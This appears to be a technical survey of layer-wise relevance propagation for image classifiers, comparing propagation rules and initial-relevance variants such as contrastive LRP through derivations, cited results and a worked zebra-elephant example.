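# The initial relevance in layer-wise relevance propagation: contrastive, softmax-gradient and selective variants compared

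## How LRP works and where its initial relevance enters

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output on a single input. For a photograph, it divides the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, and a heatmap shows these shares as colours. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. It has since spread to other kinds of network, and in 2026 researchers were applying it to biological graphs and to regression problems in the geosciences.

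LRP starts with relevance values on the output layer and passes them back one layer at a time until they reach the input. The user chooses the propagation rules, which are the formulas for sharing a layer's relevance among the neurons in the layer below, and the initial relevance, which is the set of starting values on the output layer. From 2018 on, several papers proposed changes to the initial relevance. Contrastive LRP puts negative relevance on every class other than the one of interest, softmax-gradient LRP sets the size of those negative values by the class probabilities, and selective LRP uses gradients.

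### The forward pass

An image classifier of this kind is a stack of layers. Neuron $j$ takes the activations $a_i$ of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds a bias $b_j$, and sets the result to zero if it is negative:

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j).$$

The second step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It guarantees that activations inside the network are never negative, and some of the propagation rules below depend on that. The output layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its sums $z_c$ are the logits, one score for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

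$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A logit depends only on the weights into its own neuron and the activations in the layer below, whereas a softmax probability depends on all the logits. A rise in the elephant logit therefore lowers the zebra probability even if the zebra logit doesn't change.

A linear classifier's score is a sum of products, one per input, plus a bias, and each product is that input's contribution. Samek, Arras and colleagues list the advantages of this split in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*: the contributions add up to the score except for the bias, they depend on the image as well as the weights, and their signs separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. A deep network's score doesn't split directly into pixel contributions. VGG16, the classifier in much of the work on LRP, has 16 layers and 138 million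 weights, and which of its ReLUs are active changes from one image to the next. LRP therefore applies the linear split at each neuron separately.

### Sharing relevance, and conservation

Suppose neuron $j$ already has relevance $R_j$. Its sum $z_j$ came from the products $a_i w_{ij}$, so Bach and colleagues assign to neuron $i$ the fraction $a_i w_{ij}/z_j$ of $R_j$. Neuron $i$ usually feeds many neurons in the layer above, and its own relevance is the total of what comes back from them:

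$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

This is the basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0. An input whose product has the opposite sign to $z_j$ gets relevance of the opposite sign to $R_j$.

If there is no bias, the fractions for a given $j$ add up to 1. Each layer then has the same total relevance as the layer above it, all the way down:

$$\sum_{\text{pixels}} R_i = \dots = \sum_{\text{hidden}} R_j = \sum_{\text{outputs}} R_c.$$

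This property is called conservation. Bach and colleagues made it the main constraint in their definition of LRP, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still treats it as an axiom. Because of conservation, the choice of initial relevance determines the heatmap's total.

In practice conservation is approximate, mostly because of the biases. If a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and 1 and its bias is 1, the inputs account for 4 of the total of 5, so the neuron passes on four fifths of its relevance and the bias absorbs the rest. If the bias is −1, the total is 3, so the neuron passes on four thirds of its relevance and the bias adds the extra third.

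Conservation alone is a weak constraint. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that giving every pixel an equal share of the score satisfies it, and so does giving the entire score to the first pixel. Whatever a heatmap reveals about the network must therefore come from the propagation rule and the initial relevance.

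### Which rule for which layer

LRP-0 gives useless individual values when large contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 100 and −99.9, their sum is 0.1, so their fractions of it are 1000 and −999, though the total is still conserved. Another way to see the problem is through gradients. In a ReLU network, an active neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the $z_j$ in the denominator cancels against the activation contained in $R_j$, leaving the ordinary chain rule. LRP-0 from a logit therefore gives each input multiplied by the gradient of that logit, as *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) also notes. Samek and colleagues attribute the noise in LRP-0 heatmaps to the gradients of deep networks, which change erratically between neighbouring inputs. They would reserve the rule for simple functions such as the very top layers.

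The epsilon rule, also from the original paper, adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no biases, a neuron whose sum is 5 passes on 98% of its relevance, and a neuron whose sum is 0.1 passes on half. The rule sacrifices some conservation to reduce the relevance passed on by neurons with little net input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses this value at every layer in a test on the Lorenz-63 system and describes it as relatively large. In that test, it spreads relevance more smoothly, though the result still resembles input times gradient.

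The z+ rule goes further and drops negative contributions altogether. Writing $w^+$ for $\max(w, 0)$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}\, R_j.$$

Montavon and colleagues derived the z+ rule from deep Taylor decomposition. This method treats the relevance of neuron $j$ as a function of the activations below it, finds a nearby point where that function is zero, and expands the function to first order around this root point. The first-order terms give the shares. Different restrictions on where to look for the root produce different rules. The z+ rule results from searching only among non-negative activations, which are all that a ReLU layer can produce. Its denominator leaves out the bias, so the shares add up to exactly 1 wherever there is at least one positive contribution.

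Pixels need separate treatment. After the usual preprocessing they can be negative, and a value of zero doesn't mean that nothing is there. For the lowest layer Montavon and colleagues derived a bounded rule, the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule, which uses the smallest and largest values $l_i \le 0$ and $h_i \ge 0$ that pixel $i$ can take. With $x_i$ for the pixel's value and $w^-$ for $\min(w, 0)$, pixel $i$ counts towards neuron $j$ with the amount

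$$u_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-,$$

and the neuron shares out its relevance in proportion to these amounts:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{u_{ij}}{\sum_k u_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

Both terms of $u_{ij}$ are zero or positive. A pixel receives relevance when its value is above its minimum and the weight is positive, or below its maximum and the weight is negative, so a dark pixel can count as evidence.

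Two further rules turn up often. The gamma rule adds $\gamma w^+$ to every weight, which favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones; as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z+ rule. The alpha-beta rule shares relevance separately over positive and negative contributions and gives the two groups the weights $\alpha$ and $-\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z+ rule again. How much these choices matter is easiest to see on a single neuron without a bias, with two inputs that contribute 6 and −4, so that its sum is 2, and with relevance 2 to share:

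| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 4.8 | −3.2 | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| z+ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Practitioners use different rules in different layers. Samek and colleagues illustrate LRP with a photograph of a rooster, using the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in the convolutional layers below. The resulting heatmap is strongest on the bird's head and comb.

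The z+ rule produces cleaner heatmaps, but it can assign relevance to a pixel that has no effect on the output. If a pixel feeds two identical hidden neurons with output weights 1 and −1, the two routes cancel and the pixel cannot affect the output. The z+ rule drops the negative route and sends relevance to the pixel through the positive one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes more generally that under certain rules LRP can give relevance to inputs that have no influence.

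### What goes on the output layer

In the original definition, the initial relevance hardly looks like a choice. Bach and colleagues describe a classifier with a single real-valued output $f(x)$, positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent, and they set the initial relevance to $f(x)$. Montavon and colleagues also used a single output in an early experiment. They trained a network with 400 hidden neurons on pairs of handwritten digits to output 100 if the pair contained a digit from 0 to 3, alongside a distractor from 4 to 9, and 0 if it did not. Under the bounded rule, most of the relevance fell on the digit to be detected, and the pixel relevances added up to the output, as expected from the theory. The distractor had no output neuron of its own, so they did not have to choose an initial relevance for it.

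A classifier trained on ImageNet has 1,000 output neurons, and each of them needs a starting value. The standard initial relevance for a target class $t$ is

$$r_c = \begin{cases} z_t & \text{if } c = t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, write the initial relevance in this form before they propose a replacement. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) describes the same start in words, as propagation from one class-specific neuron with its logit before softmax. If the aim is to decompose the single number $z_t$, the other logits have no part in it, so their initial relevance is zero. Whether it would be better to decompose the probability or the log-odds instead of the logit is a separate dispute.

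LRP usually starts from the activation of the winning neuron, as in *Towards Novel Insights in Lattice Field Theory with Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), an application in physics. If the prediction is wrong or another class is of interest, Samek and colleagues suggest starting from a different neuron, such as that of the true label. The heatmap then shows the evidence for a class that the network did not predict.

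Starting at the class logit is still standard practice. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) does so in every pass while comparing the epsilon, z+, gamma and alpha-beta rules on one fixed model, so that any difference between the explanations comes from the rules. Comparing the contrastive and softmax-gradient variants instead requires changing the initial relevance while keeping the rules fixed.

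### The backward pass is linear in the start

All the rules above have the same form,

$$R_i = \sum_j q_{ij}\, R_j,$$

where the coefficient $q_{ij}$ is the share of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$. The rules disagree about $q_{ij}$, but in every one of them it contains only activations, weights, biases and fixed constants such as $\varepsilon$ or the pixel bounds. The forward pass has already settled all of these. Relevance never appears inside $q_{ij}$. So if one doubles the relevance of a layer, the relevance of the layer below doubles, and if one adds two sets of relevance values, the results below add too.

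Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, write this with matrices. Each layer $l$ has a propagation matrix $T^{(l)}$ made of the coefficients, and the whole of LRP is a product of such matrices applied to the vector $r$ of initial relevance:

$$R = T^{(1)} T^{(2)} \cdots T^{(L)}\, r.$$

Now let one output neuron $c$ start with relevance 1 and all the others with 0. The result is column $c$ of the product, and this is the unit heatmap $M_c$. Any other start is a combination of such vectors, so any heatmap is the same combination of unit heatmaps:

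$$R = \sum_c r_c\, M_c.$$

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, VGG16 has 1,000 unit heatmaps, each with 50,176 values after summing over the colour channels. The image, the weights and the propagation rules determine these heatmaps, and the initial relevance $r$ determines only how much of each goes into the final heatmap. A single backward pass from $r$ computes the final heatmap directly, without computing the unit heatmaps separately, but it helps to think of them as already there when trying to understand a variant of LRP.

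A pixel that is zero in every unit heatmap stays zero whatever the initial relevance. If only the target has a non-zero entry, the heatmap is a multiple of $M_t$, and replacing the logit with any other positive number changes its brightness but not its pattern. Xiong and colleagues remark that this scale is unimportant for drawing heatmaps or ranking features. Producing a pattern not already found in a unit heatmap requires initial relevance on at least two classes.

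The signs of the initial relevance entries matter most. With the z+ rule in the hidden layers and at the output, and the bounded rule at the pixels, unit heatmaps have no negative values and each sums to 1. If the initial relevance has no negative entries, the resulting heatmap is, apart from its overall scale, a weighted average of the unit heatmaps. At each pixel, that average lies between their lowest and highest values. Removing something that the target's heatmap shares with another class's therefore requires a negative entry for that other class. Any negative relevance in the result must also come from negative initial entries, because these rules create none during propagation.

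The result holds for only one input at a time, because a different image changes the activations, the coefficients and the unit heatmaps. The initial relevance normally depends on the image too, through the logits or the probabilities. The result also requires that the coefficients not depend on the target class. If they did, each target would have its own set of matrices, and the heatmaps would no longer be mixtures of one common set.

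In practice, linearity most often fails because of clipping. Iwana and colleagues define both contrastive and softmax-gradient LRP with a final step that sets negative pixel values to zero, and their comparison shows only positive relevance, scaled so that the largest value is 1. Neither step is linear. Heatmaps can still be combined before clipping, but the result generally differs from clipping each heatmap and then adding them. Clipping also breaks conservation.

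### A zebra, an elephant and a car

The following example uses a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, and the classifier's last hidden layer has three neurons, which respond to stripes, legs and a trunk. The classifier has three classes and no biases.

| Hidden neuron | Activation | Weight to zebra | Weight to elephant | Weight to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
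| Stripes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Trunk | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The zebra logit is 2 + 3 = 5, the elephant logit is 3 + 1 = 4, and the car logit is 1. The car's small weight on legs represents the incidental connections a trained network has between a class and features that have little to do with it.

For the unit heatmaps, divide each contribution to a logit by that logit. Stripes supply 2 of the zebra's 5 and legs supply 3, which gives 0.4 and 0.6. Plain LRP multiplies the result by the logit again. In the order stripes, legs, trunk:

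| Class | Logit | Probability | Unit heatmap | Plain LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 5 | 0.721 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (2, 3, 0) |
| Elephant | 4 | 0.265 | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Car | 1 | 0.013 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

These "heatmaps" stop at the hidden layer, so they have three values instead of thousands. Continuing to the pixels would replace each hidden neuron with its pattern in the image, such as the striped flank or the eight legs, weighted by the numbers in the table. Since there are no negative weights or biases, LRP-0, the z+ rule and the gamma rule all give the same values here. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would shrink the zebra's values to about (1.96, 2.94, 0), with no other notable effect. Any difference between variants on this example therefore comes from the initial relevance.

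Xiong and colleagues mention the full vector of outputs as one possible start. In this example that vector is (5, 4, 1), and starting from it gives the sum of the three plain heatmaps, (2, 7, 1), in which legs have 7 of the 10 units of relevance. A start of 1 on zebra and −1 on elephant instead gives (0.4, −0.15, −0.25). These values sum to zero, as conservation requires, and only stripes remain positive. Clipping negative values at this layer would leave (0.4, 0, 0). In a full network the clipping happens at the pixels, where positive relevance from stripes and negative relevance from legs may fall on the same pixels and partly cancel before they are clipped.

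Plain LRP ranks legs first for both the zebra, with 3 of 5 units, and the elephant, with 3 of 4. This is a correct decomposition of each logit, but because legs contribute the same amount to both, they cannot explain why the zebra's logit is higher. Iwana and colleagues show a similar case in a toy network, where the hidden neuron that strongly feeds two outputs gets the most relevance, although another neuron separates the classes. They also found that on photographs, plain LRP with "zebra" as the target highlighted the other animals and parts of the background along with the zebra.

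## Why heatmaps for different classes can look almost the same

In the three-neuron example, the zebra and elephant heatmaps overlap on the legs but differ elsewhere. In deep networks the overlap can be nearly total, so the heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" look alike. Contrastive LRP and its successors are meant to fix this by changing the initial relevance. Whether that is the right fix depends on what causes the overlap, which researchers disagree about.

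### The same map for every class

Gu, Yang and Tresp documented the problem in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, the paper that introduced contrastive LRP. They tested three image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet), using the bounded rule in the first convolutional layer and the z+ rule in the later convolutional and fully connected layers. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small region, so they gave all of a region's relevance to the neuron with that activation. They made four heatmaps for each photograph. Three each explained one of the three highest-scoring classes, and the fourth started from ten classes at once, drawn at random from the top 100 so that their scores would be positive.

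The four heatmaps were almost identical within each of the three networks, whatever the class. They were blurry on AlexNet and sharper on VGG16 than on GoogLeNet. Even the heatmaps for the ten random classes showed the same foreground objects. For photographs of zebras and elephants together, the heatmaps for both classes showed both animals.

Heatmaps for different neurons inside the network can also look almost the same. For a picture that VGG16 classified as a toyshop, Gu and colleagues ran LRP from eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer and got eight nearly identical heatmaps. Yet the neurons were not all alike, since covering different patches of the picture mostly lowered the activations of different neurons. They compared the heatmaps by eye, without a similarity score, but later measurements support their finding.

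### Masks and switches

Deep Taylor decomposition keeps only first-order terms, but Gu and colleagues proved that, under the method's assumptions, the higher-order terms lead to the same propagation rules. Dropping those terms therefore doesn't explain why heatmaps for different classes look almost the same.

Gu and colleagues begin their own explanation with the forward pass, which determines which ReLUs are active (the ReLU masks) and which neuron has the largest activation in each pooling region (the pooling switches). In the backward pass, an inactive neuron receives no relevance, because its share is proportional to its activation, which is zero. In each pooling region, only the neuron with the largest activation receives any, and a pixel receives relevance only if it feeds a neuron that has some. None of these conditions depends on the target class, so the same neurons and pixels receive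 relevance whatever the class. They conclude that the heatmaps must be the same too.

The premises are nearly right, but under the z+ rule an active neuron receives relevance only if it also has a positive weight to some neuron above it that has relevance. The trunk neuron in the three-neuron example is active, but it receives no relevance from the zebra output because its weight to that output is 0. This condition matters just below the output layer and much less in lower layers, where each active neuron feeds many others.

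The conclusion doesn't follow, because two heatmaps can mark the same pixels and still look like opposites. For example, one could give two pixels values of 0.9 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Gu and colleagues concede that the values "may be slightly different", but their argument doesn't show why the difference should be slight.

LRP-0 has exactly the same masks and switches as the z+ rule, so comparing the two rules tests whether these are enough to make the heatmaps similar. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) used 200 ImageNet validation images and compared the heatmap for each image's true class with the heatmap for a random class, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The z+ rule scored very close to 1, while LRP-0 was in a group of methods that scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The masks and switches therefore can't be enough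 on their own to cause the similarity, and the paper explicitly rejects that explanation.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Their alternative explanation is based on the propagation matrices, which have no negative entries under the z+ rule. The columns of $T^{(1)}$, the matrix nearest the pixels, span a cone in the space of possible heatmaps. Each column of $T^{(1)}T^{(2)}$ is a mixture of those columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Multiplying by $T^{(3)}$ mixes the columns again, which usually narrows the cone further. The unit heatmaps are the columns of the whole product, so they can differ less and less as the network gets deeper.

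Sixt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the cone shrinks to a single direction:

$$T^{(1)} T^{(2)} T^{(3)} \cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^{\top}.$$

A matrix of the form $c\,\gamma^{\top}$ has rank one. Applied to any initial relevance $r$, it gives $(\gamma^{\top} r)\,c$, which is the same pattern $c$ multiplied by a number. The choice of class can then change only the heatmap's brightness or sign.

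The theorem requires the individual matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if their neurons pass relevance to separate sets of neurons in the layer below. The proof tracks the smallest cosine between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another matrix never reduces this cosine, so it approaches a limit. The limit must be 1, because a lower one is possible only in the excluded cases.

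The matrix product in VGG16 is finite, with 16 layers of weights, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the sizes of VGG16's layers, treating each convolution as if it covered a single location. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast and reached a single direction, to within floating-point precision, after seven multiplications.

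Heatmaps for different classes converge more slowly in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. A 1×1 convolution does not move relevance between locations, so the heatmaps converge only within each location. Convolutions with overlapping kernels do spread relevance to neighbouring locations, but only gradually.

Sixt and colleagues replaced the final-layer relevance in trained networks with pairs of random vectors, propagated both vectors backward, and measured the cosine similarity between the two results at earlier layers. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified backpropagation rule they tested except LRP-0, DeepLIFT (a method that propagates differences from a reference input) and, on VGG16, an alpha-beta rule with the unusually large settings $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$. The median similarity for the z+ rule exceeded 0.999999 even on a six-layer network.

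Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a random class on several networks in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They used Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to the z+ rule. The similarity was 1.00 on VGG-16, 0.97 on ResNet-18, 0.99 on EfficientNet-B0 and 0.75 on DenseNet-121. The DenseNet figure rose to 0.89 when they merged its batch-normalisation layers into neighbouring layers, which does not change the network's output. Convergence therefore also occurs on networks other than VGG-16, though its strength depends on the architecture.

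Rank-one convergence implies that the heatmaps share a pattern, but not what that pattern is. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose that the pattern is the input image. They prove that in a random network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer, rules that filter out negative terms return approximately the input, up to scale. Such a map would show the edges of every prominent object, whichever class is being explained. They present this as a rival to the rank-one account, which doesn't cover some similar methods such as guided backpropagation. The two accounts seem compatible for the z+ rule, although a theorem about a random network with one hidden layer is limited support for a claim about deep trained networks.

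They also recount a criticism of another test that Sixt and colleagues used, which randomises the weights of the upper layers and checks whether the heatmap changes. Randomising those weights tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so strongly active neurons still dominate the heatmap. This criticism doesn't apply to the comparison with a random class, which leaves the weights unchanged.

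### When the initial relevance sums to zero

With the z+ rule in the upper layers and the bounded rule at the pixels, every unit heatmap sums to 1. Let $S$ be the average of all the unit heatmaps, and let $D_c = M_c - S$ be the deviation of class $c$ from that average. Each $D_c$ sums to zero. Any heatmap is then

$$R = \sum_c r_c M_c = \Big(\sum_c r_c\Big) S + \sum_c r_c D_c.$$

In plain LRP, the heatmap for class $t$ is $z_t S + z_t D_t$, where $z_t$ is the class's logit, $S$ is the pattern common to all classes, and $D_t$ is the class's deviation from that pattern. If the deviations are small, $S$ dominates and the heatmaps for all classes look the same. If the initial relevance sums to zero, as it does in contrastive LRP, $S$ cancels exactly and only the deviations remain.

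We can extend the zebra example by adding three more layers below the hidden layer, each with one neuron for stripes, one for legs and one for trunk. Every neuron passes half its relevance to its counterpart in the layer below and a quarter to each of the other two neurons there.

| Extra layers | Zebra | Elephant | Zebra minus elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | (0.4, −0.15, −0.25) |
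| 1 | (0.35, 0.4, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.4375, 0.3125) | (0.1, −0.0375, −0.0625) |
| 3 | (0.334, 0.338, 0.328) | (0.328, 0.340, 0.332) | (0.0063, −0.0023, −0.0039) |

Each layer divides the differences by four. After three layers, both heatmaps are close to a third everywhere and look identical when plotted. The difference between them keeps its proportions, positive on the stripes and negative elsewhere, but is 64 times smaller than at the start. Scaling this difference for display so that its largest value is 1 requires multiplying it by 160, compared with about 3 for the zebra heatmap.

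Real layers are less regular than these, and the difference between classes changes as it propagates towards the input. It can contain only what the lower layers have not merged. If the product of the propagation matrices were exactly rank one, an initial relevance that sums to zero would give a blank heatmap. In practice, the heatmap shows the network's departure from rank one plus any rounding error, and rescaling magnifies both.

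Small imbalances between positive and negative initial relevance matter for the same reason. An initial relevance of 1 on zebra and −0.9 on elephant becomes (0.039, 0.032, 0.029) after the three layers. The initial values sum to only 0.1, but the common pattern accounts for most of the heatmap, and the trunk now counts as evidence for the zebra.

Sixt and colleagues find that contrastive LRP leaves the convergence problem unchanged. They compare its output to the difference between their own VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of that difference was 0.000371. Such a difference is a very small part of either explanation, but it can still be informative because it is exactly what separates the two.

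### Changing the rules instead

If non-negative matrices are the cause, another remedy is to allow negative coefficients and keep the ordinary initial relevance. Using LRP-0 in every layer does this but adds noise. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, found that a perturbation of standard deviation 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 heatmap on VGG-16 by 1.5%, against 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested. The alpha-beta rule also has negative coefficients when $\beta$ is above zero. Sixt and colleagues found that it still converges at the common setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, while $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ reduced the convergence on VGG-16 but produced noisier heatmaps.

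The rooster heatmap came from a composite that used the epsilon rule near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe this pattern as common practice and quantify its benefits in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. In their version, LRP-0 can replace the epsilon rule, and $\alpha$ can be 1 or 2. The input layer uses either the bounded rule or the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. The backward pass still starts from the logit of a single class.

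A signed rule at the top layer can produce negative relevance even when the initial relevance has no negative values. Suppose the trunk neuron had a weight of −0.5 to zebra instead of 0. The zebra logit would be 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. LRP-0 would then give stripes, legs and trunk the values (2, 3, −1), making the trunk evidence against the zebra, while the z+ rule would give (1.6, 2.4, 0). Three layers that mix everything, like those in the table, would remove the negative value again. But convolutions mix mostly within a neighbourhood, so a region that receives negative relevance from the fully connected layers can stay negative down to the pixels.

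Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate this on VGG-16 with a photograph of a cat and a dog, explaining the classes "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" in turn. LRP-0, the z+ rule and guided backpropagation, each applied throughout the network, marked largely the same areas for both classes. The composites marked the animal that matched the class and often gave negative relevance to the other. Using the flat rule in more of the lower layers made the heatmaps coarser, so that they showed a patch over the animal instead of details of its fur.

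They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the object's bounding box, using CaffeNet on about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs and VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The measure assumes that the networks rely mainly on the object. To check this, they covered either the object or its surroundings with average colours, and covering the object lowered the class's logit more. In the table, "small" means the box covers at most a quarter of the image.

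| Rules | VOC, all | VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at input | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 0.306 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| z+ rule throughout | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Equal relevance for every pixel | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

The VOC results are more relevant here because VOC photographs often contain several labelled classes, so a heatmap that marks every object scores lower. The z+ rule puts 16% of its relevance on small VOC objects, while the composites put about 31% there. ImageNet labels only one class per image, so it is a weak test of whether heatmaps separate classes. The z+ rule's overall average on ImageNet is even slightly better than that of the composite with $\alpha = 1$.

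Sixt and colleagues dispute that composites solve the problem. They tested LRP-0 in the fully connected layers with the alpha-beta rule in the layers below. On VGG-16, convergence stopped in the fully connected layers and resumed in the convolutional ones. In their view, the upper layers can make whole regions of the heatmap brighter or darker but can't select different details within a region. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained global. That network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutions work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few overlapping kernels cover nearly the whole grid.

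The later measurements by Pahde and colleagues are more favourable. On VGG-16, two standard composites lowered the similarity to a random class's heatmap from 1.00 to 0.59 and 0.57. On ResNet-18 the figures were 0.65 and 0.70, compared with 0.97 for the z+ rule. Part of that drop could come from relevance changing sign, which may lower a similarity score even when the underlying pattern is the same. Sixt and colleagues allowed for this in their weight-randomisation test by also comparing against the inverted heatmap.

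Pahde and colleagues then tried 1,296 combinations of gamma settings on a VGG-13 network, each with and without merged batch-normalisation layers. The setting in the fully connected layers had the largest effect on how similar the heatmaps for different classes were, which supports the idea behind composites. They warn against simply minimising this similarity, because heatmaps that concentrate on the main object naturally resemble one another more.

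One can also combine composites with changes to the initial relevance. The backward pass through a composite is still linear in the initial relevance, so one can still subtract one class's unit heatmap from another's. But if the epsilon rule or the biases absorb different amounts of relevance for different classes, the unit heatmaps no longer have equal totals, and an initial relevance that sums to zero may produce a heatmap with a nonzero total.

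Recent work still treats the choice of rules as unsettled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes composites as empirically more faithful to the model than any single rule, whereas *EVO-LRP* (2025) observes that implementations rarely use them and proposes an evolutionary search over the settings. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) also treats LRP as a product of matrices, but studies the size of its values. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and SwinV2-T, Binder and colleagues removed the most relevant parts of each image first and recorded how the output fell. The heatmaps became less faithful when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low, the settings that give negative contributions the most weight. In one SwinV2-T example, a $\gamma$ of 10 was too low and 1,000 was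 suitable. At 1,000 the gamma rule is almost the z+ rule, so tuning for faithfulness alone may bring back the similarity between classes.

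## Subtracting all other classes equally: contrastive LRP

Contrastive LRP (CLRP) uses an initial relevance that sums to zero, so the pattern common to all classes cancels. The target class keeps its logit, and an opposing virtual class, such as "non-zebra", receives the negative of that logit. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu and colleagues propose two ways to construct the virtual class. CLRP1 uses the network's other classes, and CLRP2 reverses the signs of the target's own weights. In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (2018), CLRP instead stands for conserved LRP, an unrelated correction for relevance lost at inactive neurons.

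### The target against the average class

CLRP1 spreads the negative relevance evenly. With $N$ classes and target $t$, the initial relevance is

$$r_c = \begin{cases} z_t & \text{if } c = t,\\[2pt] -\dfrac{z_t}{N-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Gu and colleagues describe this in words as uniformly redistributing the target's score over the other classes, and *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) repeats the description. Iwana and colleagues write it as the formula. On ImageNet, a target logit of 20 gives each of the other 999 classes an initial relevance of about −0.02. After the backward pass, a final step replaces negative pixel values with zero.

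Because the backward pass is linear, the heatmap before clipping is

$$R = z_t\Big(M_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \ne t} M_c\Big).$$

The bracket is the target's unit heatmap minus the unweighted average of the others. This equals $\frac{N}{N-1} D_t$, where $D_t$ is the target's deviation from the average of all the unit heatmaps. With 1,000 classes the factor is 1.001, so CLRP1 is almost exactly $D_t$ multiplied by the logit. CLRP1 compares every target in an image with nearly the same average, regardless of which other objects are present.

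In the three-class example, CLRP1 gives the following values.

| Target | Initial relevance (zebra, elephant, car) | Stripes, legs, trunk | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (5, −2.5, −2.5) | (2, −1.375, −0.625) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Elephant | (−2, 4, −2) | (−0.8, −0.2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Car | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (−0.2, 0.325, −0.125) | (0, 0.325, 0) |

The zebra's heatmap shows only its stripes and the elephant's only its trunk, so the two no longer overlap. But the legs supply 3 of the elephant's 4 units under plain LRP, and they are missing here because the penalties on zebra and car subtract 1.2 and 2 units from them. The photograph contains no car, and if the network had no car class, the elephant's values would be (−1.6, 0.6, 1) and its heatmap would still include the legs.

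The car's penalty is this large because a unit heatmap shows each feature's share of a class's logit. Legs contribute only 1 to the car's logit, compared with 3 to the elephant's, but that 1 is the car's entire score, so the car's whole penalty falls on legs.

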